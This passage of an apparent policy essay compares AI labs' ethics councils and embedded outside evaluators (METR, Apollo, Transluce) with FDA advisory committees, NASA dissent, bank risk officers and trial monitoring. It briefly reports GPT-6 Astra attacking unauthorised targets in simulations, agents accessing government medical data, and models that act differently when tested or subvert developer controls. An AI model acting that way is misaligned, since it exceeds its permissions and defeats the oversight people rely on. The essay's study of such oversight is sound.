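Most of those approvals came long after the vote. One year after each vote, the FDA had followed 127 of 149 favourable votes (85%) and 58 of 66 unfavourable ones (88%). The totals are slightly higher here because they include eight votes that committees later repeated. Among drugs the FDA eventually approved, the median wait was 74 days after a favourable vote and 700 days after an unfavourable one. An unfavourable vote was therefore often followed by a long delay rather than a permanent refusal.

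In 26 cases, the FDA eventually approved a drug that an advisory committee had first opposed. The agency didn't necessarily ignore its advisers, since companies may have gathered better evidence in the meantime. But the FDA held a second vote in only six of those cases, so the advisers rarely got to judge any new evidence.

An earlier study of 376 advisory committee votes on drugs and other products from 2008 to 2015 found that the FDA followed its advisers' recommendations 78% of the time, according to BioWorld. When they disagreed, the FDA was usually stricter. It turned down 48 new products that committees had supported, but later approved 29 of them, according to RAPS, a society of regulatory specialists.

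This agreement doesn't prove that the committees changed the FDA's decisions, because both study the same trials and may reach the same conclusion. Daval and colleagues add that advisers may correctly predict what the FDA was going to do, or the FDA may arrange a committee to favour the decision it wants. Still, the committees probably have some real authority, though only the FDA has formal authority.

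A lab's council would probably have less influence than these committees, because a lab that overrules its council can sell the product the council opposed, while the FDA doesn't sell the drugs it approves.

### Why public advice is harder to ignore

By law, FDA advisory committees normally meet in public. Members of the FDA's cancer drug committee vote and then explain their votes, and some say they found it hard to answer yes or no, according to *Difficulty With Binary Voting Among FDA Oncology Advisory Committee Members*. Anyone can compare the members' reasons with the FDA's decision.

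The FDA drew harsh criticism in 2021 when it approved the Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm after its advisers had voted almost unanimously against it. Several members of the committee resigned. One of them, Aaron Kesselheim of Harvard, who also co-wrote the study by Daval and colleagues, said it might be the worst FDA approval he could remember, according to Coalition for Healthcare Communication's *Only 6 Percent of Novel Drug Approvals in 2021 Involved Advisory Committee*. OpenAI faced no such criticism when it overruled its council in January 2026, because the public didn't know it had done so.

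Public reasons also help people who have the power that advisers lack. An investor, director or employee may not know enough about emotional dependence to object to a product on their own, but they can ask why the company rejected its own experts' advice. If the company has a good answer, it can give it and still launch the product.

Officials who expect embarrassing advice may stop asking for it. The FDA consulted advisory committees on 55% of the new drugs it approved in 2010, but only 6% in 2021. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, a research review, concludes that the FDA uses committees to gain legitimacy but avoids consulting them again before a controversial reversal.

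In September 2025 George Tidmarsh, then head of the FDA's drug centre, said the agency wanted to stop having expert committees vote on individual drugs. He called the committee meetings redundant because the FDA had begun to publish its drug rejection letters, according to KFF Health News' *Under Trump, FDA Seeks To Abandon Expert Reviews of New Drugs*. Peter Lurie, a former FDA official, objected that a letter only explains a decision, while a committee can comment before the FDA makes one. Holly Fernandez Lynch, a bioethicist, said experts might ask questions that neither the FDA nor the company had thought of.

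The FDA's drug advisory committees did not meet for about nine months, until April 2026, according to BioSpace's *FDA’s end to 9-month adcomm drought a ‘narrow restart’*. In March 2026, the government held a private press conference at which an unnamed FDA official criticised an experimental treatment for Huntington's disease. Lawrence (2026) wrote in *As controversial decisions mount, FDA shuns public advisory meetings* that in the past the FDA would often have called a public meeting about such a dispute.

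The FDA also went against its advisers more often in 2025, on three of seven votes, compared with 16% of votes from 2020 to 2024, according to BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025*. Seven votes are too few to show a trend, but in two of the three disagreements, the FDA approved what its advisers had opposed.

Officials can also choose advisers who agree with them. KFF Health News reported that in 2025 FDA commissioner Marty Makary convened a panel on hormone replacement therapy made up largely of experts who shared his views, and that the public had no chance to comment.

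Advisers are sometimes less cautious than the people they advise. In July 2026 an FDA committee voted to let certain pharmacies dispense two peptides, short chains of amino acids that people inject in the hope of better health, although FDA staff had advised against it. Semuels (2026) called this highly unusual in *An FDA Committee Just Voted in Favor of Peptides*. A lab's council could likewise urge the lab to release something that its safety team wants to hold back.

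Daval and other researchers have proposed rules that would make it harder for the FDA to avoid consulting its advisory committees. The agency would commit to consulting them on certain kinds of decision, publish its questions in advance and publicly explain any rejection of their advice, according to RAPS. A lab would have to keep some details secret, since a public discussion of how a model attacks computers could help criminals. But OpenAI could have published its council's vote on adult mode without helping anyone misuse the feature.

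### Are ethics councils just decoration?

Critics accuse companies of "ethics washing" when they use ethical principles mainly for public relations, and the charge easily applies to councils too. OpenAI's handling of adult mode is good evidence for it. The company introduced its council to the public, announced erotica within hours, and later told the members that it would go ahead whatever they thought.

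A council can be useful without a veto. Axon gave up facial recognition on the advice of a board it could have ignored. According to Schuett and colleagues, DeepMind's internal review committee played an important part in the release of AlphaFold, its system for predicting protein shapes. In July 2025 FDA advisers voted 10 to 1 that the evidence for a new use of the drug Rexulti was too weak, and the agency rejected the application two months later.

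A council can also matter after its advice is rejected. The Journal could report the unanimous objection only because OpenAI had asked for the council's opinion. All eight of OpenAI's appointees objected, which suggests the council wasn't only for show, since an executive who wanted that would have done better to appoint people who never object. Councils, like safety teams, may also win private arguments that nobody reports.

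Outsiders can't tell whether a council changes decisions unless they know what the company planned before it heard the advice. Knowing how often the two agree isn't enough. Suppose a council reviews 20 launches, supports 18 and opposes two, and the company goes ahead with all 20. The company has followed the council's advice 90% of the time, slightly more often than the FDA did in the study by Daval and colleagues, but the council has changed nothing. If the company had cancelled or redesigned the two launches after hearing the objections, the council would have made a difference, even though it still supported 18 of the 20 original plans.

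A company could record its plan before each meeting and publish how often it changed the plan after unfavourable advice. It would also have to consult the council before announcing a product, because an executive who has already promised it in public has a reason to dismiss objections. Altman, for example, announced adult mode about three months before the January briefing.

OpenAI may get another chance to consult the council, since it has described adult mode as postponed pending research. If it sets a new launch date before the council has seen that research, the members will have good reason to think they are there only for appearances. OpenAI could instead ask them first, publish their answer and explain any disagreement. It could still overrule them, but users and investors would know what the experts had advised.

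## What do outside assessors add?

Outside assessors test models or inspect records themselves, so they can find things that the company missed or left out. Advisers comment on what a company shows them. The members of OpenAI's well-being council were advisers, and the council knew only what OpenAI told it about adult mode.

In August 2026, Anthropic said in the public version of a report that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, read the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below 2, and that the company thought it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated that one of the private indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than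 two". An adviser who had read only the public version couldn't have known how close the estimate was to 2.

### From testing models to working inside labs

OpenAI has let outsiders test early versions of its models since GPT-4. It told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that, for o3, it gave assessors early versions and final launch candidates. The assessors included METR and Apollo Research, which studies whether models covertly work against their developers.

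Outsiders often got only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a misaligned model could do serious damage inside the company long before release. A model may also behave better when it recognises that it is being tested. And some risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model, and nobody can check those procedures by testing the model alone.

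The attack on Hugging Face happened during development, so a test of a finished model could not have caught it. OpenAI later concluded from its own tests that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*. An outside assessor needs OpenAI's records as well as its models to check a claim like that.

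METR had already begun to inspect records. When it reviewed an Anthropic risk report in 2025, it received internal documents and written answers, and interviewed key employees. For the February 2026 Risk Report, METR read a draft of Anthropic's internal review and five passages that the company had removed from the public version of the report, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D"* (2026). It also got answers to more than two dozen questions, though it still had to know what to ask for.

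METR also assessed several companies together for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The companies gave METR their most capable internal models and non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR designed the exercise to be repeated periodically instead of before each release. This schedule suits the risks of internal deployment, but a company could launch several models between assessments.

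### METR at Anthropic

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started to give a METR team employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members got company equipment, a workspace and internal tools. Anthropic can't veto their reports, as Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) notes, but it can require narrow redactions.

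METR published its first major report from this work on 5 November. A team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They were very uncertain, and would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times as fast. They guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%.

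Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the report, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the evidence could help other developers speed up. METR could still publish its main conclusions and tell readers which of them depended on redacted evidence. Anthropic's reason concerns safety as well as commercial interests, but the redactions leave outsiders unable to check much of METR's reasoning.

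A committee of the UK Parliament asked Anthropic for the full report. Pip White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December but accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard to verify. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne (2026), replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. Anthropic's stated reason for refusing applies less well to this request, since a confidential copy need not reach its competitors.

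In September, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in her own name, argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that assessors should publish their evidence. She wrote that labs' claims about losing control of AI are too imprecise for anyone to verify, so assessors have to investigate and make difficult judgements of their own. If they publish only a verdict, she argued, nobody can tell whether they investigated well, and a lab can more easily get away with hiring a friendly assessor.

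METR took no payment from Anthropic, though it used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse data. METR says donors committed about $71 million to it in the six months to August, so it can afford to work unpaid. It has also disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR would probably have to withdraw if it had to meet the independence rules for accountants. Gyges adds that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has.

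METR's criticism of the "factor of 2" claim is some evidence that these ties don't make METR too gentle. But its November report was not a hard test of its independence, because Amodei had been warning about the same acceleration since September and Anthropic broadly agreed with the findings. A harder test would be a report that Anthropic's best new model was unsafe to launch.

### Four assessors at OpenAI

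Altman promised on 12 September to give independent evaluators "employee-like access" too. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations, each with a narrower task than "employee-like access" suggests.

According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo will send six people to OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether OpenAI's training encourages models to subvert their developers' controls, whether models do so in tests or internal use, and whether anyone could detect it. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire, a company that studies models' internal workings, will mainly help OpenAI's own researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks this looks a lot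 like contract work.

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks from early December to judge how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception and similar behaviour. It has access to a few models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and can read their full chains of thought. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that this access is not comparable to an employee's.

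All four can publish, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Apollo's terms don't allow OpenAI to request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it hears from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can tell readers so.

Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained of "very narrow scopes", according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She said only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees and none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that it expected to deepen the relationships and that the industry had no standards yet for such assessments. In early December, Alex Meinke, Apollo's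 head of research, said OpenAI was treating the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

Informal contact matters because assessors can't request a record they don't know exists. Suppose the engineer with the faulty monitor wanted to tell Apollo about it. If OpenAI had not already approved her as a contact, Apollo would have to involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive with her, so she would be safer using the company's anonymous hotline.

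More promisingly, Transluce's agreement gives the board's Safety and Security Committee the complete, unredacted findings and lets Transluce take disputes to the committee. A report that management can't edit would make the committee less dependent on executives for information, even if the public never saw the full version.

### Testing by governments

Governments also test models before release. Donald Trump's executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the US government access to their top models up to 30 days before launch. The order creates no licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About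 the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) treats the result as licensing in practice.

Of the outsiders described here, only the US government is known to have taken a lab's model off the market, and it has also explained itself the least. The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about the testing framework. OpenAI had told the administration in August that it would delay GPT-6 Astra, but the public can't tell what officials then tested or whether their findings affected the launch.

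The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, works with labs by agreement and publishes some of its results. It has no known power to stop a release.

| Assessor | Access | Right to publish | Who pays | Who can end it | Power to delay a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Close to an employee's | Yes, with redactions | No payment to METR; Anthropic supplies free tokens | Anthropic, according to Gyges | None known |
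| Apollo at OpenAI | Selected models, records and staff | Two reports, with redactions | OpenAI supplies computing; any fee is unclear | Ends after four months | None known |
| METR at OpenAI | One training run at first | Yes, with redactions | Unclear | Unclear | None known |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models, selected tests and transcripts | Yes, except on internal-only models | No payment to Transluce; OpenAI covers computing | Ends after six weeks | None, but it can go to the board's committee |
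| Goodfire at OpenAI | Models' internal workings | Yes, with redactions | Unclear | Unclear | None known |
| UK AI Security Institute | By agreement with labs | Yes | UK government | Labs take part voluntarily | None known |
| US government | Up to 30 days before release | Publishes little | US government | Voluntary on paper | None in the order, but it has used export controls |

### Do the findings arrive in time?

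The UK institute published its report on GPT-6 Astra's unauthorised attacks in simulations 25 days after OpenAI released the model. Jackson reported that Robert Kirk, who leads the institute's alignment red team, found the behaviour concerning partly because the model attacked even targets it had described as real. The public learned something important from the report about a model already in use. OpenAI may have seen the results before they were published, but there is no public sign that they influenced the release.

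The timing of other findings has varied. METR published its investigation of the Hugging Face attack on 26 August, eight days before Astra's release and early enough for OpenAI to use it when judging its safeguards. METR published its reviews of Anthropic's February and August Risk Reports in May and October, respectively.

The OpenAI pilots may have the same problem. Apollo's pilot lasts four months, while OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra about a month after GPT-6 Astra. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If Transluce found a serious problem in a model awaiting launch, it could warn OpenAI and the committee but couldn't tell the public until the release.

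How much timing matters depends on whether executives act on the assessor's warnings. In the earlier worked example, two veto holders who rely on the same flawed test let through 21% of dangerous releases. Suppose an outside assessor's separate test catches 70% of dangerous releases, she finishes in time for half of the launches, and executives act on 80% of her timely warnings. Misses then fall to 15%. If she always finished in time, they would fall to 9%, and adding a veto would cut them to 6%. But if executives acted on only 20% of her warnings, finishing in time would leave misses at 18%, and adding a veto would make a much bigger difference, again cutting them to 6%. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if their findings carry little weight in decisions.

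### Should a company make the decision alone?

The day after OpenAI confirmed that it had cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, Jackson argued in the newsletter Transformer that the company had made the right decision but should not have been the one to make it. He called it "negligent and naive" to rely on any private company to judge whether its models are safe enough. OpenAI had repeatedly failed to secure its models, and had apparently taken weeks to tell Australian officials that its agents had accessed government medical data. His best argument is that even if OpenAI always decided well, Google, Meta or SpaceX's AI business could take advantage of its caution by launching something dangerous. A government could prevent that, unlike an assessor invited by one lab.

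Members of the US Congress have made three major proposals for such a power, none of which is law. Each would create a Commerce Department regulator that could block dangerous models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would go furthest on releases, because it would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside companies and could also limit how fast capabilities grow.

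A regulator would not need many experts to do this, which partly answers the objection that governments lack the people. METR's November report took about 27 person-weeks to answer one question about one company. At that rate, a regulator with about 12 full-time experts could investigate four such questions a year at each of five labs, though it would have to compete with the labs to hire them. A shortage of knowledge may be harder to fix than a shortage of staff. Cotra points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control, so a regulator's experts could disagree as much as a lab's do.

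Speed is a problem too. Thirty days is enough to repeat many automated tests, but not to do work like METR's eleven-week investigation. A regulator that waited for a finished model would have to choose between a shallow review and a long delay. Evaluators already inside the company could start during training, which is an advantage of the SAFE AI Act's approach.

Giving more people access also makes secrets harder to protect. METR had two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole an access key for public models, and in the other they probed its systems, though METR believes they got no sensitive information. A government office that held details of every lab's best models would be a much more attractive target. But if officials keep everything secret, the public can't judge whether they are careful or obstructive.

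Political pressure is the most serious objection, because officials may block a model for reasons unrelated to safety. The Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its models months after the Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk for refusing its contract terms. The two decisions may have been unrelated, but a lab that has seen both might hesitate to defy the government on anything else. Officials could also approve a dangerous model from a company they favour. A law could reduce both risks by requiring the regulator to publish its criteria in advance and give reasons that a court can review. The administration has not done this with its voluntary framework.

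## How do other dangerous industries let people stop the work?

Congress is still debating who should be able to block an AI release, but other industries faced similar questions long ago, often after a disaster. Banks employ risk officers, NASA lets engineers appeal to people above their managers, and Toyota gives assembly workers a cord that can stop the production line. These arrangements have much longer records than anything at an AI lab, and those records include failures.

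### Bank risk officers

A chief risk officer measures how much a bank could lose across all its businesses and compares the total with limits set by the directors. If a trading desk takes too much risk, the officer can press it to cut back or raise the matter with superiors. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required US banks with at least $50 billion in assets to have such an officer. The officer must report directly to both the chief executive and the board's risk committee, and so can go to the board when the chief executive favors the risk.

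The best evidence for strong risk officers is Ellul and Yerramilli's study of 72 listed US bank holding companies, which held 78% of the banking system's assets. They scored each bank on whether it had a chief risk officer, whether the officer was an executive officer, whether the officer was among the five best-paid executives, how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's, whether any independent director on the risk committee had worked in finance, and whether the committee met more often than average.

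They then compared the banks' scores for 2005 and 2006 with their results in 2007 and 2008. Banks with higher scores were more profitable and had fewer bad loans and a lower risk of extreme losses, or tail risk. The study measures tail risk as the average fall in a bank's share price on its worst 5% of trading days. A bank that scored one standard deviation higher on the index had about 11% less tail risk. Higher-scoring banks also seemed to hold fewer risky mortgage securities, but that difference became insignificant once the study accounted more fully for the banks' size.

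To check whether cautious banks were just more likely to build strong risk departments, Ellul and Yerramilli also compared each bank with itself over time, which removes any permanent difference in culture. When a bank's score rose by one standard deviation, its tail risk the next year was about 13% lower relative to the average. But a bank that has recently become more worried about risk might strengthen its risk department and cut its risks at the same time. Further statistical tests suggested that such changes in attitude could not explain the whole result, though Ellul and Yerramilli concede that the two explanations are very hard to separate.

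Dodd-Frank allowed a cleaner test because it forced some banks to adopt risk committees and chief risk officers they had not chosen to have. In *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk*, Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues (2019) compared these banks with others that already complied, and banks just above the law's size thresholds with banks just below them. They found that neither the committees nor the officers reduced risk. In the 2026 version of their study, Stulz and colleagues similarly found that banks became no safer when the law forced them to set up a risk committee, though banks that had chosen to have one were less risky, especially if its members were experts. The committee chairs they interviewed seemed to challenge management seriously, but spent much of their time on tasks required by regulators.

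Having a risk officer can even lead a bank to take more risk. Among the 157 largest US banks, those with a chief risk officer held more of the riskiest derivatives, according to the University of Toronto. *The Hazards of Expert Control* (Pernell, Jung and Dobbin, 2017) suggests two reasons. Risk experts had come to see their job as getting the best return for a given risk, and other managers may have become less careful because someone else was now responsible for risk. The second reason is the same problem as when a reviewer checks less carefully because a colleague will check too.

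The post may also be empty. Bloomberg Law's *SVB's Lack of Risk Officer Emerges as Focus for Fed, Lawyers* (2023) reported that Silicon Valley Bank's chief risk officer stopped doing the job in April 2022 and that the bank did not replace her until December. The bank failed the following March. The Federal Reserve (2023) blamed the bank's directors and managers for failing to manage their risks, and its own supervisors for doing too little about the weaknesses they had found. A risk officer might not have saved the bank, but going eight months without one suggests that its leaders placed little value on the role.

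### NASA's engineers

On the night before the space shuttle Challenger launched in January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made its booster rockets, advised against launching in the cold. They feared that the rubber O-rings sealing the boosters' joints would fail. NASA staff challenged their data, and Thiokol's team asked for a break to talk privately. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* reports that senior managers reversed the advice during the break without their engineers' agreement, after one of the managers was told to take off his "engineering hat". Challenger broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, and all seven astronauts died.

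The people who made the final decision to launch had not heard about Thiokol's written advice against launching below 53°F, its engineers' continuing opposition or the recent trouble with the joints. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident thought it highly unlikely that they would have launched if they had known all the facts. For years, NASA had played down the joint problem in briefings to management as it grew worse, and eventually accepted it as a risk of flying.

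In 2003, foam from Columbia's fuel tank hit the shuttle's wing during launch. Engineers asked for military photographs of the wing in orbit to assess the damage, but managers did not pursue the request. Columbia broke up on its return, killing another seven people. Without the photographs, the engineers could not prove that the shuttle was unsafe. The accident board observed that they had been required to prove this, when normally the programme would have had to prove that the shuttle was safe.

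NASA responded to the Columbia board's report by creating an independent technical authority and protecting dissent (NASA, 2013). There are now three such authorities, for engineering, safety and health. Their members report through a separate chain of managers from the people responsible for a programme's budget and schedule. NASA's *Waiver FAQs* explains that when a technical authority rules on one of its own requirements, the programme must obey or appeal. An appeal moves up one level in both chains at once and can reach the head of the agency.

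Anyone on a team can also file a formal dissent. NASA's *Dissenting Opinion Process* requires that the objection rest on a sound rationale, that the objector think it important enough for higher managers to review, and that they specifically ask for the process. An engineer who would have chosen differently but "can live with it" does not qualify. The two sides set out the facts together where they can. This sometimes settles the disagreement, and if it doesn't, the next manager gets a clear account of it.

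NASA says that dissents have led to safer decisions many times, but it is judging its own procedure. The 2024 flight of Boeing's Starliner capsule is a harder test of that procedure. Five thrusters failed as the capsule approached the International Space Station with two astronauts aboard. The crew recovered four of them and docked safely, and NASA spent the summer arguing over whether the astronauts should return in the same capsule.

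NASA's investigation described bitter meetings in which some people felt they had to show that Starliner was dangerous, just as the Columbia engineers had. One told investigators that opposing the optimists was like "pushing a rock uphill", according to The Space Review's *We failed them* (2026). Technical teams lacked time to analyse the data. The meetings had no published agenda, so people attended every one in case the decision was made there. The pressure had also lasted for years, with the programme spending 41 months of the five years before the flight within six months of a planned launch.

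Yet NASA chose caution and brought Starliner back empty. On the way down another thruster failed, leaving no backup for control in one direction. Losing the last thruster for that direction would have killed a crew. The astronauts returned months later in a SpaceX capsule. The procedure didn't stop managers from making dissent unpleasant, but NASA did hear the objections in the end. Having a second capsule must have helped, since it let NASA refuse the risk without abandoning the astronauts.

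The earlier decision to fly a crew on Starliner looks worse. In February 2026, NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, said that the spacecraft should not have carried a crew when it did, and that the agency had first let the programme investigate itself (Wattles, *NASA designates botched Boeing Starliner test flight a 'Type A mishap'*). Starliner won't carry astronauts again until 2028, according to Fortune's *NASA will try again with Boeing's space capsule after an earlier mission* (2026).

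### The nuclear regulator's differing opinions

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has two procedures for staff who disagree with its technical judgements. Those who work on a document can refuse to concur before it becomes final. Once the agency has taken a position, any employee or contractor can file a differing professional opinion. A panel studies the objection and reports to a senior manager, who decides. The objector can appeal, and under a 2004 NRC directive the commissioners can step in if the matter looks urgent.

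Few of the NRC's several thousand employees used its process for filing differing professional opinions. They filed 28 between 2004 and late 2014, and the agency decided 24 of them (NRC, 2014). The NRC was encouraged that only 15% of respondents to its staff survey said they would be unwilling to use the process. But most respondents had never had a reason to object, and people may overestimate how willing they would be. Objectors got an answer in those 24 cases, but the count doesn't show whether the answers changed anything.

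People who had filed an objection would be better witnesses, but there are very few of them. The Union of Concerned Scientists, which often criticises the NRC, examined a partly redacted agency study of reprisals. Its article *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment* used percentages such as 11% and 22% to infer that about nine objectors had answered the 2013 survey, and possibly only one had answered in 2016. That is too few answers to estimate how common retaliation is.

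The NRC's process for handling differing professional opinions from its staff has mostly failed by being slow. *NRC's Decision Making* (Lochbaum, 2017) describes a case in which one of two emergency generators at a reactor in Arizona exploded during a test. The plant's licence let the reactor run for up to ten days with only one generator. The NRC agreed to extend this to 21 days and then to 62, and staff filed differing professional opinions against the extensions. The agency's usual target for deciding on these opinions was 135 business days, or about six months. Unless someone treated the objections as urgent, the 62 days could end long before the staff got an answer.

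In March 2026 the NRC cut the target to between 11 and 21 business days, according to Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026). Staff will now work on one case at a time until it is finished, and will use a screening tool to put more effort into objections that matter more for safety. Two trials of the faster procedure for non-concurrence took an average of 7.5 business days, down from 59. The reform followed political pressure to license reactors more quickly, so it could also produce hastier answers. The screening could also underrate an unfamiliar danger, which may look unimportant at first.

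### Toyota's cord

A worker on a Toyota assembly line who notices a loose part or falls behind pulls an andon cord. A light comes on and a team leader hurries over. The line keeps moving to the end of the current work cycle, typically for another 5 to 30 seconds. If they fix the problem in that time, the leader pulls the cord again to keep the line running. Otherwise, it stops at a fixed position. A 1992 Toyota booklet, quoted in Lean Blog's *What Toyota's 1992 Booklet Says About Stopping the Line* (2026), gives two reasons for the delay: the supervisor gets time to help, and every station is at the same point when the line stops.

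The worker therefore has to decide only whether she needs help, not whether a fault justifies stopping a factory. The Shingo Institute's *Psychological Safety* notes that Toyota treats pulling the cord when in doubt as part of her job. The leader's job includes being available to help. Between calls, he is supposed to investigate the causes of earlier ones so that they don't recur, according to Lean Blog's *Where Was Toyota's First Andon Cord?* (2026).

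The cord's own effect on quality is hard to isolate. In 1984 Toyota and General Motors reopened a troubled GM plant in California with many of its former workers and Toyota's methods, including the cord. The plant was soon making far better cars, but it also had new managers, new training and a new agreement with the union.

The cord fails when a company copies it without ensuring that leaders respond when workers pull it. If no leader comes, or the leader complains about lost output, workers stop pulling it, and the factory appears to have fewer problems than it does. Lean Blog (2014) advises companies to agree beforehand on who responds, how quickly, and what happens if the problem remains.

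OpenAI's 30-minute rule for security alarms during training is similar, because the work is supposed to stop if nobody settles the question in time. No lab has published an equivalent rule for an employee who raises a concern about a launch.

### Data monitoring committees

In many clinical trials, neither the patients nor their doctors know who is getting the new treatment. Someone else has to check whether it is killing people, so large trials often have a data monitoring committee, a small group of doctors and statisticians independent of the company paying for the trial. A separate statistician sends the committee the results so far, broken down by treatment, and the company doesn't see this breakdown. The committee compares the results with a rule written before the trial began and recommends continuing, changing or stopping the trial. The company usually makes the formal decision, but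 it would struggle to justify ignoring a warning that its drug was causing deaths.

The committee needs a written rule because it looks at the results several times, and each look is another chance to mistake luck for a real effect. Suppose a trial has two groups of equal size and will run until 200 patients have died, with earlier looks after 50, 100 and 150 deaths. If the new drug makes no difference, each death is equally likely to fall in either group, like a coin toss. A common rule, the Haybittle–Peto boundary, lets the committee stop early only if chance would produce a split as uneven as the one observed in fewer than one in 1,000 trials. At the end, the usual standard of one in 20 applies.

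| Deaths so far | Smallest split that crosses the boundary |
|---|---|
| 50 | 37 to 13 |
| 100 | 67 to 33 |
| 150 | 96 to 54 |
| 200 (end of trial) | 115 to 85 |

With these boundaries, a drug that makes no difference has at most a 4.3% chance of appearing to help or harm. If the committee used the one-in-20 standard at every look, the chance would be about 10%. But with these boundaries, the committee would let the trial continue after 50 deaths even if 33 were in one group and 17 in the other. Many trials therefore require less evidence to stop for harm than for benefit.

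The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial had such a committee. In the 1980s doctors widely prescribed drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats after a heart attack, expecting them to save lives. The committee found 56 deaths among 730 patients taking either of two such drugs and 22 among 725 taking a placebo, a difference large enough to cross the boundary above. It had those parts of the trial stopped in 1989. Few doctors prescribing the drugs could have noticed the pattern among their own patients.

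The system breaks down if interim results leak. In 2015 Orexigen, which made the obesity drug Contrave, published results from the first quarter of a trial on heart risks. The placebo group had had 59 heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths, compared with 35 in the group taking the drug, which looked like a large benefit. Chance alone would produce a split that uneven about 2% of the time, so the result would have passed an ordinary significance test but fallen well short of the stricter boundary. By the halfway point the totals were 102 on placebo and 90 on the drug, and most of the apparent benefit had disappeared. The trial ended early without a reliable answer about the heart risks.

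### What the arrangements have in common

All five try to get evidence to someone who can act on it without relying on the people who most want to continue the work.

| Arrangement | Evidence | What an alarm does | First response | Criterion set in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank risk officer | Risks across the whole bank | Goes to the chief executive and the board committee | Depends on the bank | The board's risk limits |
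| NASA's technical authority and dissent | Engineering data, through a separate chain | Moves the dispute up a level | Meant to be timely | Technical requirements, but none for other dissents |
| NRC differing opinion | What staff learn from their own work | Starts a panel review | 11 to 21 business days for a decision, since 2026 | None, beyond screening for safety significance |
| Toyota's cord | The job in front of the worker | Summons help, then stops the line | Seconds | A standard for each job and a fixed stopping point |
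| Data monitoring committee | Results that the company can't see | Leads to a recommendation to stop | At scheduled reviews | A statistical boundary |

Protected access to evidence seems to be the most basic requirement. The officials who launched Challenger had the authority they needed but lacked the facts. Columbia's engineers could not get the photographs that might have proved their point. Clinical trials protect access best, by keeping the results from the company that hopes to sell the drug. At AI labs, by contrast, the company sees everything and decides what its directors and assessors see. Transluce's right to send unredacted findings to OpenAI's safety committee is a small step towards the clinical trial model.

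Raising an alarm also has to carry little penalty for the person who raises it and cause little disruption for everyone whose work it interrupts. The earlier worked example shows why disruption matters. Five independent reviewers with a veto each would stop 41% of acceptable releases. Suppose that an objection instead triggered a quick check, which cleared 90% of the false alarms but also wrongly cleared 5% of the real dangers. False stops would fall to 4.1%. Misses would rise from 0.2% to 5.2%, but the expected loss would still fall from 0.40 to 0.30, not counting any loss from the checks themselves. If the check wrongly cleared more than about 7% of real dangers, however, the five vetoes would have the lower expected loss.

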